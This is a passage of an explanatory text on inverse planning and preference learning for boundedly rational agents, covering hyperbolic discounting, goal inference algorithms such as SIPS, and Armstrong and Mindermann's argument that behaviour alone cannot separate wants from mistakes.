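Few people are entirely like Alice or Beth. Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2021) treat naivety as a matter of degree. People in their model can underestimate how strongly the present will tempt them and overestimate how much self-control they will have. In an extension of the model, naivety diminishes over time. The model of Evans and colleagues has no intermediate types, so it has to classify someone who expects temptation but underestimates its strength as one type or the other.

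### Acting on a mistaken belief

So far the diners know which restaurants are open. To model ignorance, Evans and colleagues replace the known state with a probability distribution p(s), the diner's belief about which state holds. After an observation o, the diner updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

p(s | o) ∝ p(s) · p(o | s)

Suppose a diner is 90% sure that the noodle shop is open and then sees from down the street that its windows are dark. If the windows are dark 20% of the time when the shop is open and 90% of the time when it is closed, the diner's confidence falls to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.09), or 67%. The diner may still be confident enough to keep walking, but that confidence falls to zero at the door, where there is a "closed" sign.

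The diner values each action by averaging over the states they consider possible:

V(p, o, a, d) = E over s from p(s | o) of { r(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[V(p(s | o), o′, a′, d + 1)] }

The inner average is over the diner's next observation o′ as well as the next state and action. The diner can therefore plan to gather information, for instance by choosing a street that passes the noodle shop and deciding there. Discounting works as before, and a diner can be both misinformed and naive.

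These diners start with wrong beliefs but revise them perfectly. They never forget that a shop is closed or ignore a sign, and they can plan to the end of the walk. The model needs further changes to describe agents who forget, ignore evidence or plan less far ahead.

### The agent as a short program

Evans and colleagues write the agent in WebPPL, a language for *probabilistic programs*, which make random choices and can calculate how probable each result is. A simplified version, without uncertainty about the state, takes about twenty lines and consists of two functions that call each other.

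The first function takes a state and a delay. It picks an action at random, calls the second function to get that action's expected value, and weights the action by the exponential of β times the value. The weighted actions together give the Boltzmann probabilities. The second function adds the discounted reward of the action to the average value of what follows. It determines what follows by calling the first function with the next state and a delay one step longer.

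That last call contains the naive agent's mistake. If it passes a delay of zero instead, the agent becomes sophisticated. A researcher can add other biases by changing how the program plans, without working out a new inference method for each. The language runs the program for each candidate set of preferences and biases, and compares the predicted actions with the observed ones.

Different routes lead to the same street corner, so the functions would recompute the same results many times if they ran exactly as written. According to the textbook, the computing time would then grow exponentially with the length of the plan. Storing each result for reuse reduces this to polynomial growth in the number of states and the time available.

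### Running the biased agent backwards

The learner doesn't know the agent's rewards, initial beliefs, k, β or type (non-discounting, naive or sophisticated) in advance. Evans and colleagues collect these in θ and apply Bayes' rule as in ordinary inverse planning, but they infer all of θ rather than only what the agent wants.

The likelihood of a walk is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Each probability uses a delay of zero, because the diner chose each step at the moment of taking it. Longer delays appear only in the diner's planning. For the prior, Evans and colleagues let each component vary independently and uniformly within fixed limits. The result is a *joint* posterior, which assigns probabilities to combinations of components. For example, it may imply that the diner probably likes the café if they are naive, but that the walk is weak evidence of what they like if they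 are merely careless.

To compute the posterior, the program replaces each continuous quantity with a grid of values and tries every combination. In a small example from the textbook, a person has ten days to do a piece of work, keeps putting it off, and finally does it at the last opportunity. The grid has eight possible rewards for finishing, five values of β and five of k, so the program compares 200 kinds of person.

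Hyperbolic discounting explains the delay well. Suppose doing the work has a utility of −1, finishing it brings a reward of 2.5 a day later, and waiting has a utility of 0. With a discount rate of k = 1, doing the work today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25, while doing it tomorrow looks worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33. A naive person faces the same comparison every morning and puts the work off again. On the last day, the alternative is not doing it at all, which is worth 0, so the person does it.

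The textbook compares this learner with one that rules out discounting. With two days left, the simpler learner infers with near certainty that the person doesn't care about the task, and it gives a last-minute finish a probability of 0.005, compared with about 0.2 for the learner that allows for discounting. When the person then does the work, the simpler learner has to infer that they cared a great deal and had been choosing almost at random for days. The other learner raises its estimate of the reward and hardly changes its estimate of the noise. The two readings of the smoker made the same forecast, but these two learners make different ones, so further behaviour can help to decide between them. The example is a simulation, though, and its behaviour is the kind that the learner with discounting was built to explain.

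### Reading the two walks

If the learner assumes that Alice knows the map, it concludes from her walk that either she is naive or her choices are very noisy. The noise has to be high because, with the illustrative numbers, if Alice didn't discount, the café would be worth 10 more to her than the donut when she reached the door of D2. With β = 1, she would enter D2 about once in 22,000 walks. With β = 0.1, she would enter more than a quarter of the time, but someone that erratic would be unlikely to walk so directly to D2.

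If she is naive, the walk puts limits on how much she likes the café. If we vary only the café's later reward, which was 20, she would go straight to D1 when it is below 17.5 and resist the donut when it is above about 33. She heads for the café and ends up in D2 only between those values. The posterior that Evans and colleagues compute similarly implies that the café is worth more to her than the donut, but not much more.

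The learner can also infer something about k from Beth's walk. In the illustrative example, a diner at the door of D2 gives in only if k is above about 0.46. If the café's later reward is 30 instead of 20, k has to be above about 0.87. The more Beth likes the café, the more strongly she must discount for the detour to make sense, since otherwise she could have walked past D2 safely. Many combinations of k and the café's reward fit the walk, so the learner can't tell from it which combination is right.

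Now suppose that the noodle shop, which lies on Beth's route, is closed, and the learner doesn't know whether she knew. She might have wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café, so the learner has to consider her beliefs and her rewards together. If she was confident that the shop was open, her route is most probable when she likes noodles a lot. If she thought it was closed, the route is no evidence of how much she likes them. A learner that assumed Beth had full knowledge would miss the possibility that she set out for noodles.

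### More donuts, but a preference for the café

Evans and colleagues then give the learner three walks by one diner. One map has a closed road, and another has an extra donut branch. The diner eats at the donut chain twice and at the café once, taking Beth's detour to reach the café.

A learner that doesn't model time inconsistency infers that the diner prefers donuts. It treats the detour as noise, which makes its predictions of future choices vague. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that the diner prefers the café, because a tempted café-lover will sometimes eat donuts when the route leads past them, but a donut-lover has no reason to take a long detour to the café.

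The conclusion is weak, at odds of about 1.4 to 1, and a simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a donut-lover with noisy choices makes each donut visit with probability 0.8 and the detour with probability 0.05. The likelihood of all three walks is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.032. A tempted café-lover might produce them with probability 0.5, but only if their rewards and discounting fall within the narrow range that makes detours worthwhile. If one in ten combinations of rewards and discounting falls within that range, and the rest almost never produce these walks, the average likelihood is 0.05. With equal priors, the probability that the diner prefers the café is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.032), or about 0.61.

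The result depends heavily on how much noise the learner expects. Lowering the chance that a donut-lover takes the detour from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the probability to 0.89. In Evans and colleagues' model, making high noise less probable in the prior likewise raises the figure above 0.59. The diner's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the learner's confidence about what the person wants can depend on how careless it assumes people are.

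The model also defines "prefers" in terms of undiscounted rewards, so the choice Alice makes at a distance counts as her real preference and the one she makes at the door counts as a lapse. Many people talk about donuts this way, but the modellers chose this definition, and the walks could not have shown whether it was right.

### Asking people to explain the same walks

To check these inferences, Evans and colleagues showed the walks to people. They assumed that people are good at working out each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations.

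In the first experiment, 120 participants knew that the diner had accurate information. After seeing two walks that suggested a preference for the café, one group saw Alice's walk and another saw Beth's. Each participant rated the plausibility of four explanations from 1 to 3. According to the plots by Evans and colleagues, the explanations for Alice were that the donut tempted her, that she wanted variety, that she preferred donuts, and that the café was too far. For Beth, they were that she was avoiding temptation, that she wanted variety, that she enjoyed the walk, and that she wanted to try the noodle shop. Temptation got the highest rating for Alice, and avoiding temptation got the highest for Beth.

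Participants found these explanations natural, and the researchers had drawn all four from the most common explanations that people wrote in a pilot study. But participants already knew from the earlier walks which restaurant the diner liked. The experiment therefore tested whether people use temptation to explain a choice that goes against a known preference, which is easier than working out the preference.

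In the second experiment, participants saw only one walk, weren't told that the diner was well informed, and wrote their own explanations. Thirty-one people saw Alice's walk and 40 saw Beth's, with the noodle shop now closed. One participant suggested that the diner didn't know about the nearer donut branch. Another thought he had gone for noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café. The researchers sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and "other".

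They then matched these categories to properties of the model's agents. For example, "didn't know D1 was open" meant that the agent gave D1 less than a 15% chance of being open, and a preference for D2 meant that the agent got a higher reward there than at D1. For each property, they calculated how probable the walk would be if the agent had it. The three highest-scoring properties were the same for people and the model, and both rankings placed false beliefs and preferences above temptation. In the model, temptation scores lower because tempted agents take this walk only for a narrow range of rewards, and most would have gone somewhere else.

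The agreement on the order is informative because the model didn't simply attribute every choice to temptation. But agreement on the top three is less impressive with only four categories, one of which is "other". The researchers also chose the categories and the cut-offs, so the experiment gives rough support for the model's ranking and very little for its exact probabilities.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks with two donut visits and judged which restaurant the diner preferred. Fifty-four per cent chose the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59%, but that figure is how confident a single learner should be that the diner prefers the café, not the share of learners who would choose it.

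The result is also close to an even split. Evans and colleagues give a 95% interval of ±7 percentage points, which includes 50%. If each person gave one of two answers, the usual interval would be about twice as wide, since 7 points is roughly one standard error for 50 people. The experiment shows that people don't simply count meals, because then nearly everyone would have said donuts. But a group that found the puzzle confusing and guessed would have produced much the same result, so the experiment can't show that most people infer a preference for the café.

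### A short list of biases

The learner can recognise only the failings that Evans and colleagues built into its model. In the first experiment, participants also considered that the diner might want variety. The model's rewards depend on the current state and action, so unless the state records earlier meals, the model can't represent an agent getting tired of donuts. Wanting a change is an ordinary explanation for why someone would eat donuts twice and then go to the café.

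A longer list of possible biases would help, but it is hard to know what to include. *What are biases anyway*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that there are many ways to build toy agents with biases and that none seems very universal, because the word "bias" covers several different kinds of object. The 2016 model already contains three kinds. A false belief is a probability distribution, discounting is a number that changes how rewards add up, and naivety is an error in predicting one's own choices. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) examines having the learner find the biases in the data instead. But adding possibilities gives the learner more ways to explain the same behaviour, and behaviour alone may never be enough to tell which explanation is right.

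A longer list also takes more computation to search. Three types of restaurant with two rewards each give six unknown numbers. If each number has ten possible values, there are a million combinations before the learner considers beliefs, discounting or noise. Trying every combination works for a model with a few street corners and three kinds of food. A model of someone's career or friendships would need far more states, and people would be much less likely to agree on what the options were. Evans and colleagues call their paper a first step and name more realistic settings as a priority.

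### Bystanders as the standard of correctness

Evans and colleagues used walks that their naive and sophisticated agents would take, rather than walks by real diners, and asked whether people would explain them in similar terms. Alice has no preferences beyond the ones in the model, so nobody could check whether the learner or the participants were right about her.

Using human judgement as the standard makes some sense for choices about donuts and cafés. People often see one another give in to temptation, and a learner whose conclusions about lunch seemed absurd to everyone would probably be wrong. But observers may blame weak will when the person was badly informed, or assume that everyone who eats a donut would rather have a salad. A learner that matched their judgements exactly would repeat these mistakes and still get a perfect score.

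Evans and colleagues hope that systems that infer preferences will eventually support people in areas where human values are complicated and choices are far from optimal. Help would matter most in those areas, but the standard is least useful there because bystanders are likely to disagree or to be confidently wrong. The paper's other priority for future work is therefore to find a way to evaluate these algorithms without relying on human inferences about preferences.

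## Agents who plan only so far, are unsure, or are still learning

People have limits besides ignorance and temptation. Researchers have treated several of them in the same way, by modelling how the limit affects people's choices and then using the model to infer what people want from what they chose.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

*Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* (Evans and Goodman, 2015) extended the approach to limited planning. According to Kumar's summary, it modelled agents who plan greedily or short-sightedly, and agents who estimate a plan's value from random simulations. One short model covered all of these and procrastination. A learner that assumed optimal planning got such agents' preferences wrong, and its errors could grow without limit.

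For example, suppose a diner ignores any reward more than three steps away. A noodle shop worth +3 is two steps away and a café is five. She picks the noodles whether the café is worth +4 or +4,000, because she doesn't consider the café at all. A learner that assumes she considered the whole map will conclude that the café is worth little more than the noodles. If the learner accounts for how far she looks ahead, it will conclude nothing about the café until it observes a walk that starts within three steps of it.

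A fixed horizon is a crude model of short-sightedness, though, because the agent has nothing to aim for when the reward lies beyond the horizon. People still act when a task has many preliminary steps. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people as planning only as far as a promising intermediate state, then planning the rest once they reach it.

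### Search a little, act, search again

One of their test worlds is a maze game called Doors, Keys & Gems. The agent wants one of three coloured gems, which may be behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent can therefore make a mistake it can't undo, such as using its only key on a door that leads to another locked door.

The agent plans by exploring possible future states, and gives each one an estimated total cost:

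f = c + h

Here c is the cost of reaching the state, and h is a rough guess at the remaining distance to the goal, such as the number of grid squares to the gem if there were no walls. The agent explores a state next with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ). This is the Boltzmann formula again, now describing how the agent plans instead of how it acts. In most of the experiments γ is 0.1, so a state that looks one step worse is about 22,000 times less likely to be explored next. The agent's mistakes come mostly from stopping the search too soon or trusting a misleading h.

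The agent searches a random number of states. A random draw after each state has a 0.05 chance of failing, and the agent stops searching at the second failure, after 38 states on average. It then follows its partial plan, and searches again only when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

To infer the goal, a learner needs the probability of the observed moves under each goal, added up over all the plans the agent might have made. There are far too many plans to list, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a sample of them. Their algorithm, *Sequential Inverse Plan Search* (SIPS), works like this:

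1. The program draws a set of hypotheses, ten for each possible goal in the main experiments, and gives them equal weight. Each hypothesis pairs a goal with a plan, which is empty at first.
2. When the agent moves, the program brings every hypothesis up to date. If a plan already covers this moment, the program reads off the next action. If not, it runs the agent's search with a new random budget and adds the result to the plan.
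3. The program multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of what it has just observed, given where that hypothesis placed the agent.
4. It rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The probability of a goal is the total weight of the hypotheses that include it.
5. If a few hypotheses hold nearly all the weight, the program drops weak ones and copies strong ones.

For example, when the agent collects a key it wouldn't need for the red gem, most of the "red" hypotheses lose weight because they predicted a different move. An optional step can bring back a goal that the program dropped too early, but the main results don't depend on it.

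### Accuracy and cost

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes Boltzmann choice and must work out how good each state is for every possible goal before it can interpret any move. They ran one version of this baseline that sampled states at random, and an "oracle" version that received the observed paths in advance and concentrated on the states along them. The oracle version could not be used while the agent was still moving.

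The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when the agent was three quarters of the way along its path, and the method's average computing time per step. In Block Words the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words, and in Intrusion Detection it attacks up to ten computer servers.

| World | States | Goals | SIPS | Plain baseline | Oracle baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
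| Taxi | 125 | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | about 100,000 | 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Block Words | about 100,000 | 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Intrusion Detection | about 10³⁰ | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

The plain baseline scored 33% with three gems and 5% with twenty attacks, no better than guessing. It hadn't found usable values for the states, so those rows show that SIPS needs less computation, not that it models mistakes better. When only a quarter of the path was visible, SIPS ranked the true goal first more often than the oracle baseline in three of the four worlds. Once more of the path was visible, the oracle baseline did so more often in all four.

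Some of the test paths also came from the same agent model that SIPS assumes. On paths from five people, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in Block Words. Accuracy fell to 43% in the worst mismatch, where simulated block-stackers judged their distance from the goal much more crudely than SIPS assumes.

The better evidence for modelling the agent's planning comes from paths with mistakes in them. In one, the agent picks up a key, heads off, then turns back for a second key that it needs for the blue gem. Once the agent turned back, the eight people watching and SIPS all switched their guesses to blue. The oracle baseline kept favouring yellow, because if any action may be a random slip, an agent is quite likely to undo what it has just done. Over ten paths, the correlation with people's average guesses was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for the oracle baseline. Eight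 people is a very small sample, but a larger study followed.

### Wrong goals, wrong plans and wrong moves

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, added two more kinds of mistake to the same model. The agent can temporarily pursue a garbled version of its goal, and it can carry out an action it didn't plan. They asked people to guess the goal at several points along 16 paths in each of two worlds, the maze and Block Words, and kept the answers of 18 participants for the maze and 27 for Block Words.

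In one Block Words path, the agent wants to spell "pear" but stacks "paer". People guessed "pear" as soon as all four letters were stacked, and the full model made the same inference. The Boltzmann model gave more probability to words like "reap", which take fewer moves to reach from "paer". In a maze path, the agent uses a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem and then can't open the second. People took this as strong evidence that it wanted the red gem. The Boltzmann model shifted probability towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

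The full model's guesses had a correlation of 0.87 with people's in the maze and 0.86 in Block Words, the best of the models tested. When the maze agent took only a few false steps, though, models that allowed only for random slips did slightly better than the full model. The Boltzmann model also did well on short-sighted plans in Block Words, probably because the agent only had to undo one or two moves. So random noise is a decent substitute for a model of planning when mistakes are brief, but not when they are long or permanent.

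As with the donut walks, the main measure is how well the model agrees with bystanders, and the researchers designed the paths to contain the kinds of mistakes their model assumes. Participants were better at guessing goals than at explaining errors. In Block Words, they noticed 70% of the mistakes when asked, but correctly identified wrong moves only 20% of the time.

In these models, researchers choose the settings for how much agents plan, or fit them for everyone at once. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) infers how much an agent computes together with its goals. This matters because a wrong turn is weaker evidence of what someone wants if they think two moves ahead than if they think ten ahead.

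### What close calls reveal

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that uncertainty can make preferences easier to infer, even though the learner has to consider what the person believed as well as what they wanted.

Their running example is an emergency doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. She can make two errors. Let c be the cost of treating someone who isn't having a heart attack, and 1 − c the cost of sending home someone who is. If the chance of a heart attack is q, the expected costs are:

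- treat: (1 − q) · c
- send home: q · (1 − c)

Treating is at least as good as not treating when q(1 − c) ≥ (1 − q)c, which simplifies to q ≥ c. The doctor treats everyone whose risk is at or above c, so the risk at which she starts treating shows how she weighs the two errors. If she treats a patient with a 12% risk and sends home one with a 9% risk, c lies between 0.09 and 0.12. She therefore considers a missed heart attack about 7 to 10 times as bad as a false alarm.

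Now suppose a perfect test gives every patient a risk of 0% or 100%. A doctor with c = 0.1 and a doctor with c = 0.4 would make identical decisions, so no amount of data could tell them apart. Their decisions would differ only for patients with risks between 10% and 40%.

Laidlaw and Russell show that, to find c to within ε, the learner needs a number of decisions that grows in proportion to 1/(p·ε), where p measures how common cases near the threshold are. If risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p is 1, and a precision of 0.01 takes on the order of 100 decisions. If borderline patients are a tenth as common, the learner needs about ten times as many decisions. With the perfect test, no cases fall near the threshold, so p is zero and the formula gives no finite number.

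This also works when the doctor isn't ideal. Suppose she goes by symptoms and never looks at the heart trace. Her best rule is then to treat when the risk, calculated from symptoms alone, is at least c. A learner that accounts for what she ignores can therefore recover c almost as before, but one that assumes she read the trace may be badly wrong. If the symptoms suggest a 30% risk and the trace lowers it to 5%, her decision to treat shows only that c is at most 0.30, but the second learner will conclude that c is at most 0.05. Laidlaw and Russell prove that a learner can still find c when it has to work out which information she uses, provided that the possible ways of ignoring information meet a smoothness condition.

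The basic result also assumes that both the learner and the doctor know the true risks. A learner can use borderline cases to infer how a person weighs errors only if it is right about what that person believes. For example, suppose a doctor overestimates every risk by a factor of two and treats whenever she thinks the risk is at least 20%. She starts treating at a true risk of 10%, so the learner infers that she considers a missed heart attack 9 times as bad as a false alarm, when she actually considers it 4 times as bad.

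### Watching someone find out what they like

The people described so far all know how much they want each outcome. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still finding out. In its example, the user of a film service tries several genres before discovering that she likes thrillers most. The service can observe what she watches but not how much she enjoys it.

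They consider two assumptions about how she learns. One is that she is a *no-regret learner*. Her regret is the total reward she would have got by choosing the best option every time, minus the total she got. "No regret" means that her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero as she makes more choices. For example, if her total regret is 10 after 100 evenings and 100 after 10,000, the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

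Such a viewer's favourite is easy to learn. The service can assume that she likes best whatever she watched last. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the service acts on this guess, its total loss is at most 1 more than her own total regret (with rewards between 0 and 1), so its average loss also shrinks to zero.

Her choices may not show how strong her preferences are. Suppose she watches a thriller every evening. She has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 to her and everything else is worth nothing, but she also has no regret if she likes all genres equally. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so any method of inference must be badly wrong in at least one of them, and watching her for longer doesn't help. This matters when the thrillers run out, because the service has no basis for choosing what to offer next. A particular viewer might experiment enough to reveal her second choice,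 but the no-regret assumption doesn't guarantee it.

The other assumption is that she makes Boltzmann choices based on her current estimate of each reward, and that her estimates converge to the truth. The service can then infer the rewards from how often she picks each option. If over many evenings she picks thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, then with β = 1 thrillers are worth ln 2 ≈ 0.69 more to her than comedies, and comedies are worth ln 3 ≈ 1.10 more than documentaries. Her early misguided choices stay in the data, but 20 evenings of them make up only 2% of the first 1,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks if she learns fast enough and keeps choosing every option reasonably often. Their bound is weaker for options she rarely picks.

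The second viewer reveals more because she never stops choosing things she likes less. With β fixed, she will watch documentaries about one evening in ten for the rest of her life, so her regret keeps growing and she isn't a no-regret learner. The service also has to know β, and the theory requires her to end up with perfect estimates of her own rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out people's bounded rationality.

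For Boltzmann learners, they prove a result about the largest error in the inferred value of any option. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the service can closely match her choice probabilities and that acting on the inferred rewards would leave her only slightly worse off. Proving the first conjecture would be enough to prove the second. Both are open for a single choice repeated many times, as in the film example, and for sequences in which each action changes the situation.

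A service that also chooses films for her could affect what she finds out. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, a LessWrong post, discusses earlier work on a robot that assists someone who is still learning her own preferences. If she most often suggests the option with the best average so far, the pair can eventually settle on the best option, but the robot has to try other options for her at a carefully chosen rate.

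### Beyond mazes and grids

Learning from comparisons spread quickly to language models partly because its choice model takes little computation. The program only has to compare two rewards, whereas inverse planning has to run a planner for every combination of wants and limitations being considered.

SIPS can greatly reduce this computation. Intrusion Detection has 10³⁰ states, and listing them at a billion per second would take about 30 trillion years. The plain baseline sampled a tiny fraction of them, took five hours to prepare, and did no better than chance. SIPS needed about six minutes of preparation and then under seven seconds for each new observation.

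But someone had to write down what every action in that world requires and changes, and supply the 20 goals in advance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people have unlimited possible goals, many of which are only steps towards other goals. The real world also includes chance events and an unlimited range of actions, which their test worlds lacked. Faster planning doesn't help with these problems until someone has a usable description of the situation.

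Work from 2026 studies more complicated agents, though not necessarily in more complicated worlds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove theorems about general kinds of learner. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) infers the preferences of language models from their choices in games that last several rounds. A language model is far more complex than a simulated diner, but the researchers can still describe the state of a game by the number of rounds left and the relevant history. To value a move, they also have to assume how the game will unfold and how the other player will respond. Changing those assumptions can change the move's value even if the preferences stay the same.

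## Whether behaviour can separate wants from mistakes

Every method so far starts with an assumption about how people plan. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue that a person's behaviour can't show whether such an assumption is correct, even if the learner knows exactly what that person would do in every possible situation.

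This is a claim about *identifiability*, which is whether unlimited data would single out one answer. Some failures of identifiability are harmless, and a learner can fix others by observing people in more varied conditions.

### Dollars, cents and unreliable buttons

Suppose Omar buys a drink every day from a machine that sells coffee, tea and water. If coffee is worth 3 to him, tea 2 and water 1, he will make the same choices as if they were worth 30, 20 and 10, or 103, 102 and 101. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this ambiguity *representational* unidentifiability, and compare it to counting someone's pay in dollars or in cents. They prove that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, never changes which policies are optimal. The constant has no effect because their agents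 collect rewards forever, but it would matter to someone who could choose when to stop. The learner can fix the scale by convention, for example by giving the worst outcome 0 and the best 1.

A bigger gap in the learner's knowledge arises because Omar always buys coffee, so his purchases don't show whether he prefers tea to water, or by how much. Amin and Singh call this *experimental* unidentifiability, and the remedy is to change his environment. If the coffee runs out, the learner sees his second choice. To find out how much he likes tea, it can make the buttons unreliable. Suppose coffee is worth 1 to Omar and water 0, and the learner offers him either a guaranteed tea or a button that gives coffee with probability q and water otherwise. If he always takes the better option on average, he presses the coffee button whenever q is greater than the value of tea. The learner starts with q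 at 0.5 and then sets it to the midpoint of the remaining range each time, so each choice halves the range in which tea's value can lie. Seven choices narrow it to less than 0.01.

Amin and Singh prove that a learner who can choose what every action leads to can recover a person's whole reward function with only a logarithmic number of experiments. This fails only if the person has no preference between outcomes, because any behaviour is then optimal for them.

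Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a related result for people who make Boltzmann choices. With ten states and three actions in each, there are 30 unknown rewards but only 20 independent choice probabilities, because the three in each state add up to one. Ten numbers therefore remain undetermined, however long the learner watches. Also watching the same person in a sufficiently different environment, or with a different discount factor, determines the rewards up to a constant.

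Both results require the learner to know the planner. Amin and Singh assume that the person always chooses the best option, and Cao and colleagues assume Boltzmann choice with a known β. If Omar overestimates how often the coffee button fails, the seven experiments will produce a precise but wrong value for tea.

### One set of purchases, three accounts of Omar

Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption that the learner knows the planner. They define the planner as a function p that maps a person's reward function R to the policy they follow, π = p(R), so p captures everything rational or irrational about the person. A *planner-reward pair* (p, R) is *compatible* with the person's behaviour if p(R) equals their policy. The learner already knows the whole policy, so it can predict the person perfectly and gains nothing from further observation. It only has to split the policy into a planner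 and a reward function.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p produces π when given R (that is, p(R) = π). To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

The planner in the proof ignores its input, which may look like a cheat. But Omar's purchases also fit planners that do use the reward function. Suppose he buys coffee if there is any, tea if the coffee has run out, and water if both have:

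| Account of Omar | Coffee | Tea | Water | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He wants what he buys and is rational | +1 | 0 | −1 | He takes the available drink with the highest reward |
| He wants the opposite and is perfectly anti-rational | −1 | 0 | +1 | He takes the available drink with the lowest reward |
| He wants nothing and follows a habit | 0 | 0 | 0 | He goes down a fixed list: coffee, tea, water |

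All three accounts predict the same purchase from every possible stock of drinks, so no experiment with the machine could tell them apart. But they differ on how a robot should help him. On the first account it should bring him coffee, on the second it should bring water, and on the third what it brings makes no difference.

Nobody would seriously believe the second account, but the same ambiguity arises in cases where people do disagree. A smoker may want to smoke, or may want to stop and keep giving in. If someone buys a product after seeing an advertisement, it may have told her about something she wanted, or it may have manipulated her into acting against her wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show that planner-reward pairs can represent both possibilities and that both fit the purchase.

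### Half of the worst possible regret

Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues to show that a robot unsure what Omar wants can guarantee little by playing safe. Whatever policy it follows, under some reward function its regret (the reward it misses out on) is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function.

The half comes from comparing a reward function with the same function with every sign reversed. Take the reward function with the largest possible regret, M, which is the gap between the best and worst totals anyone could achieve. Reversing the signs makes the best policy the worst. The robot's regret under the original rewards is its distance from the top of the range, and under the reversed rewards it is the distance from the bottom. These distances add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more.

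In Omar's case M is 2, the difference between coffee and water. If the robot brings coffee, its regret is 0 on the first account and 2 on the second. If it brings tea, its regret is 1 on both, and no drink has a lower worst-case regret.

This bound describes the worst case, which may be unlikely. A learner that assigns the anti-rational account a probability of one in a billion should bring coffee, and will rarely be wrong to do so. But the observations can't determine that probability, because both accounts predict them equally well.

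### Why a preference for simplicity may not help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever infinitely many theories fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether the same preference would work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. A learner that favours simplicity gives shorter programs a higher prior probability.

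They describe three degenerate pairs, which fit any policy:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner always produces the policy.
- The reward function gives 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward function gives −1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

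All of these are about as short as an explanation of the behaviour can be. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a million bits long. Applying the planner in any compatible pair to its reward function yields the policy. If the instruction to do so takes 100 bits, no compatible pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits, because the pair plus the instruction would then be a shorter program for the policy. We can build a degenerate pair by adding a few lines to the program for the policy, such as "give 1 if the action matches". If those lines also take 100 bits, the degenerate pair is at most 200 bits longer than the shortest compatible pair.

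A preference for simplicity also does little to determine the sign of the reward function. If a sensible pair (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does the pair in which every reward is negated and the planner negates them again before using them. Describing the second pair takes only a few extra symbols, and possibly none, since "take the lowest" is as short as "take the highest".

Measuring running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem. The habit account takes no longer to run than the policy itself, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the other two degenerate pairs can run almost as fast if the planner can read the reward function's code. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This rules out all three degenerate pairs, but not a pair that explains Omar's mornings by habit and his afternoons by a desire to do whatever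 he does.

### Is the sensible account longer?

The argument so far doesn't show that a learner would choose a degenerate pair. If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, a sensible pair 200 bits shorter than the degenerate ones would be overwhelmingly favoured. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need to show that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it is, with mostly qualitative support.

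Their main reason is that a sensible account has to specify how large every mistake is. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The account has to imply how strong this bias is for each person and product, not just that it exists, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain almost no information about mistakes, because under the first two the person never makes any, and under the other every action is equally bad.

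They also point out that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people gave different answers about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So any sensible account includes judgements that the behaviour doesn't determine. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer wants from behaviour, without success.

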